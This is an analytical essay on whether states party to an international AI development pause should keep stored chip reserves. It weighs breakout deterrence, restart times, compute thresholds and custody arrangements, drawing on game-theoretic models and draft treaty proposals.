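An agreement on AI could easily fail. The Plan A co-author cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, and puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal at around 20 per cent. These are guesses, but they come from people who want such a deal. A government might refuse to join if it had to destroy its chips, because it would have nothing to fall back on if the agreement collapsed. A reserve would let it sign even if it half expected the agreement to fail.

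A reserve might also keep the agreement from collapsing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, each of which can secretly resume development. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts too, and the cheater ends up in an ordinary race instead of pulling ahead alone. In the paper's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1.0 from a race. If the victim could not restart, the cheater would get 3.2 even if caught, so cheating would always be better than restraint. If the victim can restart, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection lowers the cheater's average payoff to about 2.5, which removes the advantage of cheating.

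The payoffs in Gan's model are invented, and the leader in it restarts chips that it never put in storage. But the argument also applies to stored chips. If the ability to restart chips deters cheating, a reserve could deter it while the chips stay in storage.

A state might also need the reserve in case a country that never signed begins to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers such a country that starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, and begins to build a site for them. The signatories would want to stay ahead of it.

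### Other sources of computing power

A state with access to working chip factories might not need a store of chips. In late 2025, the five largest chip designers shipped 100,000 H100-equivalents about every two days.

The state would probably also have chips running existing models, and a government that wanted to resume training could take over some of them. 100,000 H100-equivalents would be less than 1 per cent of the 15 million delivered by early 2026.

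A separate reserve therefore adds something important only if the agreement has also shrunk the working fleet and closed the factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or a chip supply chain might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Even a modest store would then be valuable to a state that wanted insurance or to one that wanted to cheat. The draft limits chip production to stop states from accumulating stocks that would shorten the time to a breakout.

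### Restarting stored chips

Before it can be used, a stored chip needs a server, electricity, cooling and, for a large training run, very fast links to thousands of other chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server, the network and the cooling together draw as much again, 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts, roughly the average use of 100,000 American homes.

How long a restart takes depends mostly on where the chips are. Chips left in their racks in a working data centre, with the power off, could probably run again within days or weeks, after testing. Chips in a warehouse would first need a data centre. Finke, using figures from Epoch AI, puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, and the fastest plan for a site of about a gigawatt at twelve months. A state without a suitable grid connection would take longer. If a state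 had kept an empty hall with power and cooling, it would need less time, since it would only have to install and connect the servers.

The parties could choose how long it would take to return stored chips to use. The US military stores inactive warheads without tritium, and inspectors could similarly require states to store chips without their fast network links, or to destroy the links.

Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice before withdrawing, a period based on the same construction record. That is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. If a rival gave that much notice, a state with chips in a warehouse would have just enough time to build a site for them, so it would not need chips on standby. A rival that broke out in secret would give no notice.

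### What 100,000 chips can compute

A store might hold 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that a training run uses 40 per cent of their capacity. In one day the chips would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^24.

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. It requires approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The table shows how long chip stores of different sizes would take to reach these limits, and to complete a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit for new runs.

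| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (monitoring starts) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 10^23 (ban on further training) | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10^24 (ban on new training) | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |

Training on all the stored chips would exceed the main limit within one working day and the limit on further training of existing models within an hour. Further training may be the more useful shortcut for a state leaving the agreement, because it would still have its old models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations.

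The 29 days for the largest run are a minimum, because developers also need experiments, data, repeated attempts and further training before a model is useful. Even so, a store big enough to work as a hedge is also big enough for a breakout. A store of 1,000 chips, which would take a month to reach the main limit, would be far too small to match a serious rival.

The same store of chips can also become more powerful with age, whereas a stored warhead at best keeps its yield. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 4 × 10^23, or less than three hours on 100,000 chips. The draft agreement restricts research largely for this reason.

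### Detection and response time

Nuclear negotiators learned to treat detection as only part of verification. According to Gan, a 1989 American assessment of the START treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's model expresses this as a requirement that detecting a breakout and restarting together take less time than the cheater needs to catch up.

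In the model, the follower starts six months behind. It needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has been getting most of its progress from the leader's ideas and has fewer left to copy as the gap closes. But the model assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months during the pause, which shortens the catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two.

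By these figures, stored chips would need to restart quickly to work as a hedge. If restarting takes four months, inspectors have eight months to detect a breakout at the start of the pause, but less than two months once the pause has lasted two years. If the chips need a new gigawatt site, the leader would restart too late even if the breakout began on the first day of the pause. Gan finds that an agreement can hold until month 18.9 if the chips can restart instantly. With a four-month restart, the same formula gives only about four months.

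An agreement limiting chip production would slow this clock, but stored chips would not if the state that owned them could use them in a breakout.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. To cut that success rate to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to find a breakout after about five months on average, which takes roughly three and a half times as much monitoring as the countries in Gan's example would be willing to pay for. However, a successful breakout may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes the leader during a three-year pause still loses the race after the leader restarts, so a breakout benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead.

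The size of the project affects how soon anyone would find it. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. A secret site small enough to escape notice would need years for a run of 10^26 operations, while the chips in the declared store could finish it in a month. Inspectors would see broken seals on the declared store almost immediately, but they would then have little time to respond.

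Experts disagree about whether detecting a dangerous project almost immediately would be soon enough. Plan A would require research data centres to publish their activity as it happens, so Kokotajlo expects rival companies and governments to notice such a project about as fast as anyone could. He contrasts this with monthly audits, which would leave a month for cheating between visits. Forethought answers that a delay of several days could be fatal. Under Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033. Forethought estimates that this would make a runaway period of AI progress 25 times faster, so a year's progress might take two weeks. That objection applies much more to Plan A's enormous data centres than to a small, fixed reserve.

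Governments also have to agree on what they have seen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan posted online, points out that radar can detect an enemy missile launch, while a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts, who often disagree. Any realistic response time has to include the time they spend arguing. Finke notes a similar problem with withdrawal clauses, since countries may dispute whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as they still do over North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

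### Stored chips and the banned activity

Reserve warheads add to a force that stays deployed. A state that complies with an AI agreement has no equivalent force for stored chips to add to, because the agreement forbids the training runs themselves. The chips would mainly be useful for carrying out those runs.

This makes the reserve much more alarming to a rival. A government that saw another country connecting 100,000 chips could not tell whether that country was responding to a violation or committing one. If both had stored chips, each would have a reason to connect its own first. Forethought describes the same temptation in Plan A, where a country that fears a secret project elsewhere may want to begin its own before it is too late. Uploading American warheads could also provoke Russia, but Russia could wait to respond because its deployed warheads would still deter an attack.

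Some uses of stored chips would avoid the problem. A state might want more computing power to run existing models, for example to find weaknesses in its own networks before a hostile AI does. The Plan A co-author suggests stocking cold storage with chips that have a fixed, relatively safe model built into the hardware and can run nothing else. Such a reserve would expand an activity the agreement allows and would be of little use in a breakout.

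### The delay before a capability appears

The Navy may take months to load extra warheads onto a submarine's missiles, but each warhead can deter an attack as soon as it is loaded. Switching on a stored chip gives the state no such immediate benefit, because the state must first train a model and then find a way to use the model.

Suppose a rival trains in secret on 100,000 chips for two months before inspectors find out, and the victim needs four months to restart. The rival then has a six-month lead, enough for six training runs of 10^26 operations each. If the victim restarts 100,000 chips, it will never catch up in total computation while both keep training. With 200,000, it would catch up after another six months. A reserve meant to undo a breakout therefore has to be larger than the rival's project, faster to restart than chips in a warehouse, or both.

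The threat of a restart can deter the rival from cheating before any chip is switched on, as in Gan's model. But the threat is weak if the cheater would still be ahead after the restart. Gan assumes that a timely restart returns the two countries to an even race, but a late restart with an equal number of chips would not.

### Whether racing protects the state that restarts

The United States does not expect its reserve warheads to turn on it, but many people who want an agreement on AI fear that a superintelligence would turn on the country that built it. Scher and colleagues think that building superintelligence with anything like current methods could kill everyone, whoever builds it. If they are right, a second country that starts racing to build it would add to the danger from the first rather than cancel it.

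In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if one country advances and 40 per cent if both do. A victim that restarts therefore doubles the risk, but it recovers a half share of control over the future, which Gan values at four times everything else the country would get from surviving. With these numbers, Gan's formula gives restarting a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.8, so it is worthwhile. Restarting would not be worthwhile if control were worth less than about 2.7 times everything else.

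In Gan's separate simulation, the chance of catastrophe when both countries race at full speed is much higher, at 80 per cent. Using that figure instead of 40 per cent reduces the benefit of restarting to 0.4, less than the extra cost of development alone. The threat to restart would then be a bluff, and it would not deter a rival that knew this.

A government that took this view would do better to stop the rival than to race it. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on diplomacy and sanctions and, if those fail, on disrupting the rival's project by other means. It would have countries keep their chips in known places, partly so that other countries could disable them. None of these measures requires a reserve of chips. Yet Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who suspected a secret project might have to weigh the danger it posed against the danger of ending the agreement and building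 superintelligence themselves.

People who see AI mainly as a source of national advantage come to the opposite conclusion. Semafor reports that Plan A drew criticism from accelerationists, who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If the main danger is falling behind, a state should restart as soon as it can, with as many chips as it can. But someone sure of this would not want the agreement at all. A reserve makes most sense to a government that is worried enough about AI to stop while others stop, but would restart if a rival did.

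That describes many real governments fairly well. A government's view can also change during a long agreement because, as Forethought points out, presidents change and public support for a pause may fade. A cautious government could build a reserve that a later government was eager to use.

### Custody of surplus chips

The parties could leave surplus chips under national control, place them in joint custody, let civilians use them, or destroy them. For each option, the table shows what a state could do after it withdrew. The times are based on the construction figures above, and those for restarting chips already in place are rough judgements.

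| Arrangement | What the state could do after withdrawal | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| National control, in a working data centre | Restart the whole store alone | Days or weeks |
| National control, in a warehouse | Restart the whole store once it has a site | Four months or more if it must build |
| Joint custody | Nothing without the other custodian, unless it seizes the chips or defeats the locks | Depends on the locks and location |
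| Permitted civilian use | Switch working chips to training and lose their services | Days or weeks, longer if the fast links are gone |
| Destruction | Nothing until it has new chips | Months if factories are open, perhaps a decade if they are gone |

Keeping stored chips under national control best insures their owner against the agreement's collapse, but it gives rivals the least protection if the owner decides to break the agreement. Inspectors could warn that a state was taking chips out of storage, but they could not stop it.

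Joint custody, which could use sites in a third country or locks that need codes from both sides, reverses this. It is almost useless as insurance against the other custodian, because the state would need its rival's consent to release the chips just when the two fell out. It would work much better against Finke's outsider, since both custodians would want to respond and could release the chips together.

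Joint custody is also easier to accept for stored chips than for working ones. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that under Plan A each country would put its economy at its rival's mercy. For example, if China's economy depended less on data centres than the United States' did, China might decide that it could gain by destroying both sides' data centres. A country that lost only idle chips would suffer much less.

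Civilian use wastes the least, because the chips earn money instead of losing value in a warehouse. But it also makes it easier for a state to break out of the agreement, because the chips already have power, cooling and staff. Protection against breakout therefore has to come from continuous monitoring and slow network links. A state that diverted many of the chips would also have to cut off hospitals, companies and its own ministries, a deterrent that warehouse storage lacks.

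Destroying declared chips prevents countries from using them to break out of the agreement, but it makes hidden chips more important. The Plan A co-author cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, which would be about 75,000 H100-equivalents based on the early 2026 total. Such a project would be small next to millions of supervised chips, but if every other country had destroyed its chips, it would be the largest in the world, and nobody could match it until the chip factories reopened.

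Plan A combines several of these arrangements, with working data centres that the rival can destroy and a cold-storage reserve that survives. By 2040 in the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both countries lost their new data centres and fell back on cold storage, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States, so Forethought doubts that China would carry out the threat to destroy data centres. Equal reserves would remove that reason to hesitate, but the United States would give up its lead in chips. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.
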